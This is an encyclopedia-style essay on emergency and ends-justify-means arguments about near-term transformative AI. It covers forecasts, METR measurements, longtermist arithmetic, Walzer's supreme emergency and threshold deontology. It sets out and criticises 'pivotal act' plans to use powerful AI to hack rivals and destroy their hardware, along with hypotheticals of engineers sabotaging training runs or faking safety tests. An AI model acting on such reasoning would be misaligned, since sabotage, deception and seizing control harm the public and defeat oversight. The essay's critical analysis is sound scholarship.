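# Emergency framing and ends-justify-means reasoning when transformative AI is thought to be near

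## What an emergency argument about AI claims

An emergency argument about artificial intelligence (AI) is an argument that some moral rule, legal procedure or open debate should give way because AI will soon transform the world or destroy it. People have long argued this way about wars and epidemics. With AI, the emergency is mostly a forecast, and those who make the argument disagree about what will happen.

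An emergency argument about AI is usually about the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Other writers refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people, though definitions vary. The most worried writers tend to mean superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best people at nearly everything. Estimates of how soon any of these will arrive are called "timelines". An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's future.

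In plain form the argument has five premises:

1. The event is near.
2. The stakes are extreme.
3. Ordinary action will not suffice.
4. This particular extraordinary act would help.
5. There is no time to consult others.

The speaker concludes that the extraordinary act is permissible, perhaps even required, although a rule would normally forbid it.

The form of the argument is sound. A woman walking home sees smoke pouring from a neighbour's window and hears a child crying upstairs. The fire will reach the child within minutes, and a life is at stake. Nobody answers the bell, the fire engine is a quarter of an hour away, and she has no number for the owner, who is at work. She can get to the stairs if she breaks down the door, so she does, and everyone approves, including the owner. Her case is stronger because she can see the fire, people know from long experience how house fires develop,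 and the damage is limited to one door, which she can explain and pay for tomorrow.

Any one of the premises could be false for AI even if the others are true. The event may be decades away, or it may come soon and fall well short of catastrophe. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes critics who take AI's risks seriously and expect it to surpass people in many fields, but doubt that it will escape human control in a sudden burst of self-improvement. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose warnings politicians often cite, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%, according to the news site Common Dreams. That is appallingly high, but it also means he thinks humanity is much more likely to survive.

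Ordinary action might also be enough. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and to pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist. If Congress can pass such a law in time, nobody needs to act illegally to prevent the disaster. The extraordinary act might have no effect, or do harm. A saboteur who cripples one company's data centre leaves its competitors running, and a government that races to build AI first may push its rivals to race as well. Finally, there may be plenty of time to consult others before acting. An engineer who believes that disaster is six months away can still spend a day or two talking to a colleague and a lawyer.

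A person who gave each of the five premises an 80% chance, and treated them as independent, would have to give about a 33% chance that all five are true. But the premises are not independent. If the event is nearer, ordinary politics is more likely to come too late, but the extraordinary act is also less likely to work, because secret programmes and new agencies take time to build.

### Urgency and importance

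Much of the force of an emergency argument about AI comes from its deadline. In *Enacted Appreciation and the Meta-Normative Structure of Urgency*, the philosopher Elliot Porter (2024) points out, without reference to AI, that reasons can stay the same while their urgency changes. It is always important that a patient's brain gets oxygen, but once the heart stops, a nurse's reasons to perform CPR grow more urgent by the minute, until the patient dies and both the reasons and the urgency are gone. A student's reasons to revise become less urgent when the teacher postpones the test, even if the student has not heard and is still in a panic. Porter therefore separates urgency from the sense of urgency, which may track it well or badly.

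He adds that the fact that an opportunity is running out is not in itself a reason to act. Someone who counts both the value of the opportunity and the closeness of the deadline is counting one reason twice.

Suppose a researcher thinks it would be wrong to lie to a regulator about an AI model if transformative AI were twenty years away, and then learns that it is two years away. On Porter's account, she has not gained a new reason to lie. The news may matter indirectly, because honest approaches that would have worked over twenty years may be too slow if she has only two. But she would have to show that they are too slow, and she can't do that by citing the date alone.

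Porter still accepts that urgency can be real. In one of his cases, a patient is suffering progressive nerve damage and a doctor has a drug that would probably halt it. A test to confirm this takes a day, and the drug needs a further four to ten days to work. Waiting for the test would give the doctor certainty, but the nerves lost in the meantime would not grow back. Porter concludes that urgent considerations close off further deliberation, and that someone who goes on deliberating can be at fault even if she eventually does the right thing. People who warn that AI is an emergency can fairly use this argument against those who always want one more study.

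In Porter's view, closing deliberation changes how a person should decide, but not which act has the best reasons behind it. The length of the window also matters. Someone giving CPR cannot stop for a minute's discussion, but someone who believes that action can secure a good outcome only within the next year would use about 2% of that time by consulting others for a week.

### From the facts to the act

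A person could accept all five premises and still refuse to act, because deciding when a moral rule can be overridden requires a moral view, which the premises don't provide.

Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. If lying to a murderer about where your friend is hiding saves the friend and harms nobody, a consequentialist holds that you should lie. Many other people believe in constraints, moral rules that forbid an act even when it would produce more good. In the standard example, a surgeon could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five dying ones, but a constraint against killing forbids it.

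Much of the dispute about AI emergencies depends on the difference between naive and careful consequentialism. A naive consequentialist breaks a rule whenever his own direct calculation favours doing so, and ignores bias, error and indirect effects. For example, a tester at an AI company might fake a dangerous result because he thinks delaying the release will save lives. He leaves out the chance that he misjudged the model, and the chance that somebody finds out and nobody believes the next tester's genuine warning. A careful consequentialist counts those risks and will often keep the rule.

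### How near people think it is

As of December 2026, informed estimates run from months to decades.

The most discussed short-timeline forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They mean roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Inc. Russia reported that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees "a reasonable chance" of a disaster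 within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Mother Jones calls the six-month timescale an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom think in terms of a few years.

Hinton's warning that Congress has "maybe a year" left is about when the last chance to act will pass, which can come well before the event itself.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a panel of experts and practised forecasters, is at the other end, with a median expert forecast of 2050 for AGI. The survey set a high bar for AGI, which Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, defines as AI that beats a top-tenth expert at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs. The forecast is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, according to the institute's June 2026 summary, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI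 Timelines*. So part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from people forecasting different things. Part of it may also come from the survey's age, since it closed in May, before the evidence that changed so many people's views in November.

The track record of slow forecasts is also a reason to discount them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with eighteen months of progress and found that expert forecasters of world events had underestimated it the most, AI experts had also underestimated it, and company leaders had overestimated it only slightly. Eighteen months is a short period for judging a forecast about 2050, but the results do count against dismissing short timelines as company hype.

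### What the measurements support

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR updated it on 20 November 2026 with new results on public models, presented in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon is now about one working week and doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

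People find this alarming because year-long tasks would soon follow week-long ones. A working year is about fifty times as long as a working week, so going from one to the other takes between five and six doublings, or about twenty months. If the trend held, models would reach year-long tasks in the summer of 2028. Measurement errors would not shift that date much. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would shift the date by about four months, while the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

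The larger doubt is whether the test tasks resemble real work, since most have results that a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, which takes judgment, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Figures from inside OpenAI also look quite different from the test results. In *Research acceleration*, the company estimated that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. The two measures are not strictly comparable, but completing about half of two-to-four-hour tasks is far short of completing half of week-long ones. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data like this that the gap between the forecasts and real work is growing.

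The finding that did most to shorten timelines in November came from METR, whose researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, another leading AI company. They concluded that its models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI's own help. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate possible, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports its caution that the index behind the estimate covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can do little to test the figure. On a similar metric, OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress.

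Lifland and colleagues name METR's Anthropic study as the biggest single influence on their new forecast. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the group's timelines had barely changed. Even the group's most aggressive model then gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they now infer. Forecasters are right to revise their forecasts when the evidence surprises them that badly, but a forecast that changes so much in three months can change again.

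It is reasonable to take seriously the chance that AI will be able to do AI research on its own within a year or two, but not to treat any date as known. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it fails when the crucial events come later. This matters most for irreversible acts. Someone who sacrifices his reputation or his freedom because he believes everything will happen in 2027 will have neither in 2030, when he may need them.

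### One form, several causes

Even knowing exactly when transformative AI will arrive would not settle which extraordinary action to take. Lifland and colleagues conclude from their forecast that the industry must urgently pause or substantially slow down, and several AI companies had by then backed a voluntary slowdown. Others who also expect superintelligence conclude that the United States must not let China build it first, and so they see caution itself as the danger. Sanders and Casar want a new Cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology, and more drastic proposals would have the state take charge of building it. All of these people can agree that transformative AI is near and the stakes are extreme, but they disagree about what would help.

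## The case that very high stakes override ordinary moral rules

A woman who breaks down her neighbour's door to save a child is right to do so, even if the owner once told her never to enter the house. Rules we would normally follow seem much less important when a child's life is at stake. Some people apply the same reasoning to AI, arguing that because it could kill everyone, almost any act that makes this less likely must be permissible, and perhaps obligatory.

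You don't have to be a consequentialist to think that very high stakes override ordinary moral rules. Plenty of people who believe that lying is wrong in itself would lie to save a city, and human extinction is far worse than the loss of a city.

### How many lives are at stake

About 8 billion people are alive today, so an act that cuts the chance of human extinction by one in 100,000 saves 80,000 lives in expectation. In 99,999 cases out of 100,000 the act makes no difference, and in the remaining case it saves everyone. If a doctor could save 80,000 people by telling one lie, hardly anyone would tell her not to.

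Longtermists, who think we should be particularly concerned with making the far future go well, also count the people who might live later. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill (2021) estimate how many there could be. If humanity lasts a million years, as a mammal species might, with ten billion lives per century, 100 trillion (10¹⁴) lives are still to come. If our descendants fill the Milky Way, the number rises to 10³⁶.

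The largest possible futures account for most of the expected number of future lives. A 50% chance that nobody lives in the future only halves that number, while a 1% chance of a trillion lives per century for 100 million years multiplies it by 100. Greaves and MacAskill settle on 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion) expected lives and think any reasonable estimate is at least that high. By their estimate, cutting extinction risk by one in 100,000 saves 10¹⁹ expected lives.

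This reasoning goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2003 that total utilitarians should above all maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space. It is called the "astronomical waste" argument because, if the universe stays empty, all the lives it could have held are wasted. Delay wastes some of them too, but far fewer. If civilisation could last a billion years, a delay of a thousand years loses a millionth of that time, so even a one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk would justify the delay. Longtermists who fear AI are therefore usually willing to slow it down.

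On Greaves and MacAskill's estimates, the argument depends on counting future people. They estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by at least one in 100,000. They assume a 0.1% chance of catastrophe this century, which they consider highly conservative, and suppose that the money would remove 1% of that risk. The same $1 billion spent on bednets, at $4,000 per life, would save about 250,000 people from malaria. If we count only people alive today, that is about three times as many as the AI spending would save in expectation.

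But Greaves and MacAskill also cite a survey in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5%. At that level the billion dollars would save 4 million living people in expectation, and at Hinton's 10–20% it would save 8 to 16 million. Someone who is that worried doesn't need to count trillions of future people to conclude that the stakes are enormous. But if the risk is much lower than she thinks, she loses most of her case. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes the same point about longtermism as a whole, since many longtermists regard AI as the leading existential risk of this century.

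### The stakes-sensitivity argument

Large numbers show that an outcome would be very good, but not that you may do wrong to bring it about. Greaves and MacAskill try to get from the value of outcomes to what people ought to do without assuming consequentialism. They speak of "axiological stakes", meaning how much better some outcomes are than others, and of "personal prerogatives", meaning people's permission to favour their own lives and projects. Their stakes-sensitivity argument has two premises:

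1. A person ought to choose an option close to the best available whenever the axiological stakes are very high, no serious constraint forbids it, and only fairly minor prerogatives have to give way.
2. The most important decisions people face today meet all three of these conditions.

It follows that people ought to choose a near-best option in those decisions. If the future is as large as they think, that option will be near-best for the far future.

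They support the first premise by pointing out that few people agree with Kant that it is wrong to lie even to save a friend's life. Most people also accept that in wartime they may have to give up luxuries, live apart from their families, and even risk their lives. A morality that ignored the stakes would get these cases wrong.

For the second premise, they mainly have in mind a philanthropist choosing between charities and a graduate choosing between development economics and AI safety research, neither of whom has to wrong anyone to choose well.

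So the argument doesn't justify sabotage or fraud in the name of safety, because it applies only to acts that violate no serious constraint. Wilkinson reads it the same way in *How to neglect the long term*. Greaves and MacAskill allow that torture may be wrong whatever the stakes. They also say their view would not justify the guillotine even if the French Revolution turned out well in the long run, because something close to absolutism is much more plausible for serious constraints, and because there will almost always be another way to achieve about as much good. France, for example, could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror.

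Their argument can override only a preference for luxuries, a more congenial career, or a comparatively minor constraint. They don't say whether the constraint against stealing a company's data is minor enough to override.

It is hard to stop there, however. *In defense of stakes sensitivity* calls their principle "extremely modest", because moderate opponents of consequentialism already accept that high enough stakes override even the most serious constraints. Suppose someone believes that you may kill one innocent person to save a million others. Counting only people alive today, an act saves a million expected lives if it cuts extinction risk by one in 8,000. With 10²⁴ future lives, a cut of one in a million trillion is enough. A letter to a member of Congress would reduce the risk by at least that much, and so would a murder. A person who starts from ordinary moral views and adds the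 longtermist estimate can therefore find that no moral rule binds her any longer.

Greaves and MacAskill's two reasons give little protection against this. The first is a moral judgment that someone with a finite threshold doesn't share. The second is probably true of most atrocities, but a person making an emergency argument denies that it applies, since she thinks ordinary action won't be enough.

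A better way to resist is to deny that the lives add up like this. A commenter on *In defense of stakes sensitivity* credits Andreas Mogensen with the objection that an outcome can be vastly better in total and still give us only a weak reason to act, because tiny benefits to a great many people may not combine into one overwhelming claim. In *Staking our future*, Mogensen also rejects a bolder principle, which he attributes to Greaves and MacAskill, that constraints become insignificant at high stakes and people should simply do whatever is best. The 2021 version of their paper no longer contains that principle, and the Global Priorities Institute (2021) announced that the paper had changed significantly since 2019.

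Suppose a researcher could slightly reduce the risk from AI by framing an innocent colleague for misconduct. The colleague would certainly lose his career, while each person who benefits would gain only a tiny improvement in her chances. On Mogensen's view, the colleague can fairly complain that nobody else has nearly as much to lose.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that this proves too much. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War also made very little difference to any other individual, yet he was surely right to fight. This is a good reply to someone who wants to stay at home, but the researcher's case is different because she sacrifices her colleague, while the soldier risks his own life.

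Karri Heikkinen thinks longtermists would do better to argue that such views are false than to try to accommodate them. Floris (2026) accepts that distant future people have rights, but argues that these rights are less stringent than those of people alive now. That would make it harder to justify wronging a living person for the sake of future people.

### The view stated openly

Few people defend the unrestricted version in print, but some do online. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AI could cause extinction, rejected rule-breaking even in a despairing post on the forum LessWrong. One commenter disagreed, writing that people should adopt "deontology-violating strategies" (ones that break moral constraints) if these offered "+1e-5 odds of success", an extra chance of about one in 100,000.

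He has the arithmetic right. One in 100,000 is worth 80,000 living people, and most rule-breaking does far less harm than 80,000 deaths.

But nobody can measure such a chance. In the same discussion, someone proposed cartels to slow AI research and an indefinite halt to the supply of computer chips. When another participant asked how likely this was to work, the proposer called the odds low and reported being "not well calibrated on sub 1% probabilities". One per cent is a thousand times larger than one in 100,000, so someone who can't tell probabilities apart below 1% can't know whether a plan offers the benefit that is supposed to justify it.

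### Pivotal acts

The most drastic plan drawn from this reasoning is the "pivotal act", in which the first group with powerful AI uses it to stop everyone else from building their own. The group might hack into its competitors' systems and destroy their data, send tiny robots to wreck their chips, turn public opinion against them with automated media campaigns, or threaten them.

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022) wrote that he had heard dozens of people argue for a pivotal act, at least a dozen of them seriously. They reason that AGI could cause extinction unless its makers align it very carefully with human values. They believe that even if the first group succeeds, somebody else will eventually build an unsafe system if free to do so. They conclude that the first group should use its AI to destroy everyone else's hardware.

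Critch accepts that AGI is dangerous and that somebody must prevent the unsafe projects, but he denies that the first group has to do this alone and by force. Before a company has AGI, it will probably have other surprising capabilities, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who had not believed the danger was real. Those outsiders can then help regulate the technology.

He also argues that the intention does harm long before anyone can act on it. A company with such a plan has to hire people who are comfortable treating the rest of the world as an adversary, so other institutions become reluctant to work with it. As the team grows, its members start to suspect that colleagues with more conventional opinions are likely to defect. If the company obtains a powerful weapon, its staff will feel pressure to use it before competitors can shut them down.

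Meanwhile, employees leave and talk, and rivals find out about the company's plans. The rivals now have a reason to race, since the winner will control the future. They also have reason to fear for their physical safety, because a company ready to invade their data centres might hurt the people inside. Critch expects frightened rivals to take more risks.

Suppose a pivotal act has one chance in 1,000 of preventing extinction, which its planners count as saving 8 million expected lives. If rivals respond by cutting corners on safety, and this adds one in 500 to the risk of extinction, the added risk amounts to 16 million expected deaths, and the plan loses 8 million expected lives overall. The planners calculated the benefit correctly but left out how other people would react.

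Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, for example if an AI escapes onto the internet, but he objects to AI companies doing it. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he proposes that many people and institutions bring about the change through many separate acts. This takes more coordination but involves less extreme risks.

One commenter answered that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. In his view, people who favour pivotal acts doubt that anyone can persuade the United Nations or a major government to act, and that doubt isn't a logical error. This seems to be the main point of disagreement, and events since 2022 have given Critch some support. The bill from Sanders and Casar and the AI companies' own backing for a slowdown suggest that evidence can change influential people's minds. But the bill isn't law, and a company can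 abandon a voluntary slowdown at any time.

### Tiny probabilities

Suppose you can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, but if you take it, the thousand people will die and you will almost certainly save no one. A theory that requires you to take such gambles, however small the probability, is called "fanatical". Greaves and MacAskill, who use this example, regard fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways their own argument could fail.

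Fanaticism, the willingness to give up a certain good for a tiny chance of a vastly larger one, is surprisingly hard to avoid. Suppose you would trade a certainty of saving a thousand people for a 99.9% chance of saving a million, and then trade that for a 99.8% chance of saving a billion. If you accept every trade of this kind, you end up preferring an almost hopeless gamble to a certainty. To stop, you must at some point refuse a vastly larger prize because the chance of winning it is slightly lower. Greaves and MacAskill take this argument from Beckstead and Thomas, and tentatively conclude that the drawbacks of avoiding fanaticism might be too great.

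They also argue that the probabilities aren't tiny for society as a whole. People wear helmets to guard against a one-in-a-million risk of dying, which is roughly the risk of cycling 35 miles, and a billion dollars might reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe by ten times that much. They are less confident that this argument holds for individuals. If it takes $10 billion to cut the risk by one in 100,000, a donor who gives $10,000 cuts it by one in 100 billion.

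A lone rule-breaker is in the donor's position, even if he thinks that AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone. His case depends on how much his own act changes that figure, and usually it will change it very little. The comparison with helmets doesn't help him much either, because wearing a helmet harms nobody. Nobody would call it a sensible precaution if a cyclist pushed a pedestrian under a bus to reduce his own risk of death by one in a million.

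### Whether the act helps or harms

An act meant to lower the risk of extinction can raise it instead. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who would not have thought of promoting science and might instead have spread Christianity, perhaps by violence. They accept that we may be overlooking something equally important. But they think it would be too pessimistic to say that funding AI safety research is as likely to backfire as to succeed.

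That seems right about research, but sabotage and deception are different, because they give other people strong reasons to retaliate. Suppose an act has a 51% chance of cutting extinction risk by one in 100,000 and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount. In expectation it saves 1,600 living people, but if the two chances are swapped, it kills 1,600. Hardly anyone can judge the politics of AI well enough to tell a 51% chance from a 49% chance.

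Counting 10²⁴ future people vastly increases both the expected benefit if an act helps and the expected harm if it doesn't. This makes it more important to judge correctly whether the act will help, but the number of people isn't evidence of whose judgment is correct.

The same reasoning also permits opposite acts. Suppose an engineer at an AI company secretly corrupts a training run because she believes the company's next model could kill everyone. Her colleague fakes a safety test to get the model released because he believes delay would let a dictatorship build superintelligence first and entrench its rule forever. Greaves and MacAskill also count such permanent rule among the great dangers. If each engineer gives the act a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, they have the same justification.

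The second engineer could also make his argument without counting future people. Roughly 60 million people die every year. If he thinks advanced AI would soon prevent most of those deaths, he will think a year's delay would lead to nearly as many expected deaths as a 0.75% risk of killing everyone.

A defender can say that only reasonable forecasts count. Greaves and MacAskill say that what someone ought to do depends on the probabilities she ought to assign, not the ones she happens to hold. This standard excludes cranks but not either engineer, because well-informed people disagree widely about when transformative AI will arrive and what it will do.

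This is not contradictory, since under any sensible theory people with different evidence should act differently. But the company ends up with a ruined model and a false safety report, which neither engineer wanted.

### Singer's warning

The utilitarian Peter Singer gives the best-known warning about this way of thinking. In *The Hinge of History* (2021), he argues that if we treat extinction risk as the overriding concern, our present problems shrink to almost nothing and we can justify "almost anything that increases our odds of surviving". He notes that people used communist and Nazi visions of the future to justify terrible crimes. He would rather reduce extinction risk in ways that also benefit people alive now, such as helping them escape poverty and get an education. An essay from the Prindle Institute (2022) largely agrees, and presents this approach as one answer to the charge that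 longtermism leads to fanaticism. However, schools and clinics are unlikely to also be the best defence against dangerous AI.

Longtermists reply, in part, that critics have misread them. Critics quote Bostrom as saying that reducing existential risk should be priority number one, two, three and four. *Response to recent criticisms of longtermism* points out that his sentence begins with "for standard utilitarians", and that he isn't a consequentialist himself. MacAskill likewise says he believes in moral constraints and rejects the idea that the ends always justify the means.

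They also deny that the problem is unique to longtermism. Anyone who would kill one person to save 10,000 faces the same objection, even if they care only about the next ten years, according to *Response to recent criticisms of EA "longtermist" thinking* (EA is effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good).

This is logically correct, but hardly anyone is in a position to save 10,000 people by killing one, so a person with that view will rarely have occasion to act on it. By contrast, someone who multiplies every small chance by a trillion trillion lives will often see reason to override ordinary rules. Michael Walzer's idea of a "supreme emergency" is much narrower, because the threat must be imminent as well as disastrous. The same reply to critics also considers the worry that politicians could use longtermist priorities to justify aggression against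 their enemies. They could do this without believing the philosophy, because no opponent can check a claim to have reduced the risk of extinction by one in 100,000.

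## The case that rules give way only in a supreme emergency

Most people think it would be wrong to kill one innocent person to save two others, but also wrong to let a million people die rather than tell a lie. They believe that moral rules bind us in ordinary life, and even in ordinary disasters, but give way when something truly terrible is about to happen. Someone with this view can take the danger from AI very seriously and still reject most of the rule-breaking that people propose in response.

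The political philosopher Michael Walzer gave the view its best-known form in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). The rules of war forbid deliberate attacks on civilians. Some just-war theorists allow no exceptions, as Primoratz notes in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*. Walzer allows one, for a "supreme emergency". The danger must be both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind, such as the enslavement or massacre of a people. Even then, leaders may not attack the innocent while they have another way to fight and win.

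Walzer requires a danger to be both imminent and grave because people at war tend to treat imminence alone as enough to justify breaking the rules. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin wrote that a man with his back to the wall will use any weapon he has, whatever he has promised. Walzer answers that losing a war always feels like this, but defeat may mean anything from the loss of some territory to the deaths of millions of people. Someone who says only that AGI is a year away is making Baldwin's argument, since we can't tell from the date how bad the result will be.

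### The bombing of German cities

Walzer's main example is Britain's decision to bomb German cities. In June 1940 British bomber crews had orders to aim at specific targets and were forbidden to bomb indiscriminately. In November, after the German raid on Coventry, their orders were to aim at the centre of a city. By early 1942 they were to aim at built-up areas, not at dockyards or aircraft factories. By Walzer's count, the campaign killed about 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians, and seriously injured another 780,000.

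France had fallen, Hitler's armies were winning everywhere, and bombers were the only offensive weapon Britain had. They could operate effectively only at night, and they were very inaccurate. A 1941 study found that about two-thirds of the planes attacked their target, and only a third of those, or roughly two in nine of all the planes, dropped their bombs within five miles of it. If Britain wanted a bombing offensive, it had to aim at something the size of a city.

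Walzer imagines himself in Churchill's place and supposes that Germany's eventual defeat would be much less likely without the bombing. He calls bombing a wager, in which he commits a crime that is certain, killing innocent people, in the hope of preventing an immeasurable evil, a Nazi triumph. He can't be sure that it will work, and even if Britain wins he may never learn whether the killing was necessary. But he thinks he must take the wager if he has studied the case closely, taken the best advice he can get and looked for alternatives, and if his sense of danger isn't "hysterical or self-serving".

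By the summer of 1942 this justification no longer applied. Churchill himself said in July that Russian resistance and America's entry into the war had opened up other ways to win. The raids continued, and most of the German civilians they killed died after the emergency had passed. Defenders of the later raids argued that they would end the war sooner and save lives overall. Walzer rejects this argument even if the calculation is correct, because the question by then was how soon the Allies would win and how many people would die first, and no longer whether the Nazis would win.

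He also condemns the bombing of Hiroshima. American leaders said they had to use the atomic bomb to avoid an invasion of Japan in which several million people might have died. But they needed to invade only because they insisted on unconditional surrender, so they themselves were threatening the slaughter they claimed to be preventing. Walzer thinks they owed the Japanese people an attempt at negotiation first.

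A programme started in an emergency can also continue after the emergency ends. Many of the scientists who urged President Roosevelt to build the bomb were refugees from Europe who feared that Hitler would get one first. In November 1944 they learned that German scientists had made little progress, but by then their own work was largely finished and politicians controlled it. Albert Einstein said that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would never have lifted a finger". Anyone who wants to suspend a rule until the danger from AI has passed should therefore say in advance how we will know that it has passed, and who will then be able to stop the work.

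### Doing wrong when you have to

Walzer thinks that civilians keep their right not to be attacked even in a supreme emergency, so a leader who kills them is guilty of a crime even when he has to do it.

Milder versions of this apparent contradiction occur in everyday life. If you miss your sister's wedding because you stopped to help at a car crash, you did the right thing, but you still owe her an apology. Guilt also has a practical use in an emergency. A leader who expects to answer for what he does is likely to wait longer before breaking the rules, and to stop sooner, than one who thinks the emergency absolves him in advance.

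The philosopher Brian Orend thinks that even a supreme emergency gives no moral permission to break the rules. He sees it as a tragedy in which every option is wrong, because a government must either murder civilians by bombing them or fail to protect its own people from murder. But people who face destruction will fight to survive whatever philosophers tell them, so Orend offers prudential rules, meaning rules about what is likely to work. They should take extreme measures only as a last resort, with survival as their sole aim and a reasonable chance of success. They should also announce the measures publicly and appeal to other countries for help.

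So Walzer's leader can say that he did what he ought to have done, while Orend's can say only that the wrong he did was sensible.

### Who else may claim the exemption

Waldron (2020), in *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, asks whether Britain's enemies could also invoke a supreme emergency if Britain could. A German leader in early 1945 could have said that his country faced an imminent and horrifying defeat. Coleman (2015), in *Even Dirtier Hands in War*, reads Walzer as limiting the exemption to victims of aggression, which would exclude Germany. This limit is reasonable, but governments usually believe that the other side was the aggressor.

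Waldron concludes that Walzer is reasoning aloud, and responsibly, about what happens when the stakes are so high that the ordinary restraints are no longer viable, and is not proposing to change the laws of war. If that is right, nobody should write a supreme-emergency clause into a company's safety policy or a treaty on AI, where every party could cite it.

Other critics accuse Walzer of inconsistency because he condemns both utilitarian reasoning and terrorism by small groups, yet lets states kill civilians to prevent a terrible outcome. Lund (2011) defends Walzer in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*. Lund accepts that the doctrine is morally troubling, but finds it "tightly cabined" and consistent with Walzer's belief in several kinds of moral value, including the value of a political community.

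This defence makes the exemption harder for private individuals to use. Walzer says a person may not kill an innocent bystander even to save her own life, and he admits he isn't sure he can explain why a nation may. An engineer who breaks the law to stop AI may be trying to save everyone, so Walzer's remark about self-defence doesn't settle her case. But she acts for a community that never asked her to, and in Walzer's examples the decision belongs to people who hold office.

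### Where the threshold lies

Threshold deontology is the general view that constraints hold until the harm they would allow becomes grave enough. Breaking a constraint is wrong if the harm averted is no greater than that constraint's threshold, even if the act would do more good than harm. Above the threshold, the consequences decide. Thomas Nagel once suggested, as an illustration, that the threshold for killing an innocent person might be about fifty deaths.

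The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* distinguishes a fixed threshold, which is the same for every constraint, from a sliding one, which rises with the seriousness of the wrong. A fixed threshold gives strange results. If it were 1,000 lives, you could not lie to save 900 people, but you could torture someone to save 1,100. Most defenders therefore prefer a sliding threshold, as Cook (2017) does in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*.

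But a sliding threshold brings the view closer to consequentialism. Suppose you may kill one person only to save more than fifty, two people only to save more than a hundred, and so on. A consequentialist who counted every death she caused as fifty deaths would reach the same verdicts. Deontologists can reply that their reasons differ, because they think the victim has a right not to be killed. Still, anyone deciding whether the rule applies today has to make the same calculation as that consequentialist.

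The legal philosopher Larry Alexander attacked thresholds of both kinds in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000). Suppose the police may torture an innocent person only if at least 100 lives are at stake. A terrorist has hidden 99 hostages with a bomb, and he will reveal where they are only if the police torture his innocent mother. To reach 100, the police lure a man in a wheelchair close to the bomb, and then they torture her. The terrorist talks and everyone survives. By putting one more person in danger, the police have apparently made torture permissible.

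In another of Alexander's cases there are 100 hostages, so the police begin torturing a woman. The terrorist then reveals where one of the hostages is. Only 99 are now in danger, so it seems that the police must stop. If they do, they will have tortured her to save one person.

Cook replies that luring the man is a separate wrong, because the police use him to justify using someone else. 100 lives are only just enough to justify the torture by itself. In the other case, he thinks the police should continue, because the torture as a whole will save 100 people.

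These replies deal with the tricks but not the underlying problem. If the man wheels himself into range by accident, nobody has wronged him, and one extra life still changes the verdict. Cook also accepts, in his second reply, that if the terrorist stops talking after fifty hostages, the torture was never permissible, but the police would find that out only after they had tortured her.

Even without such cases, it is hard to say why the threshold should be at 100 rather than 90 or 200. Ellis (1992), in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, compares the threshold with a speed limit. We know roughly when a driver may break the limit to get a heart patient to hospital, because both the limit and the driver's reason for breaking it are about saving lives. But deontologists think murder is wrong in itself, not because of how many people it kills overall. Ellis doesn't see how anyone can weigh a wrong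 of that kind against a number of deaths.

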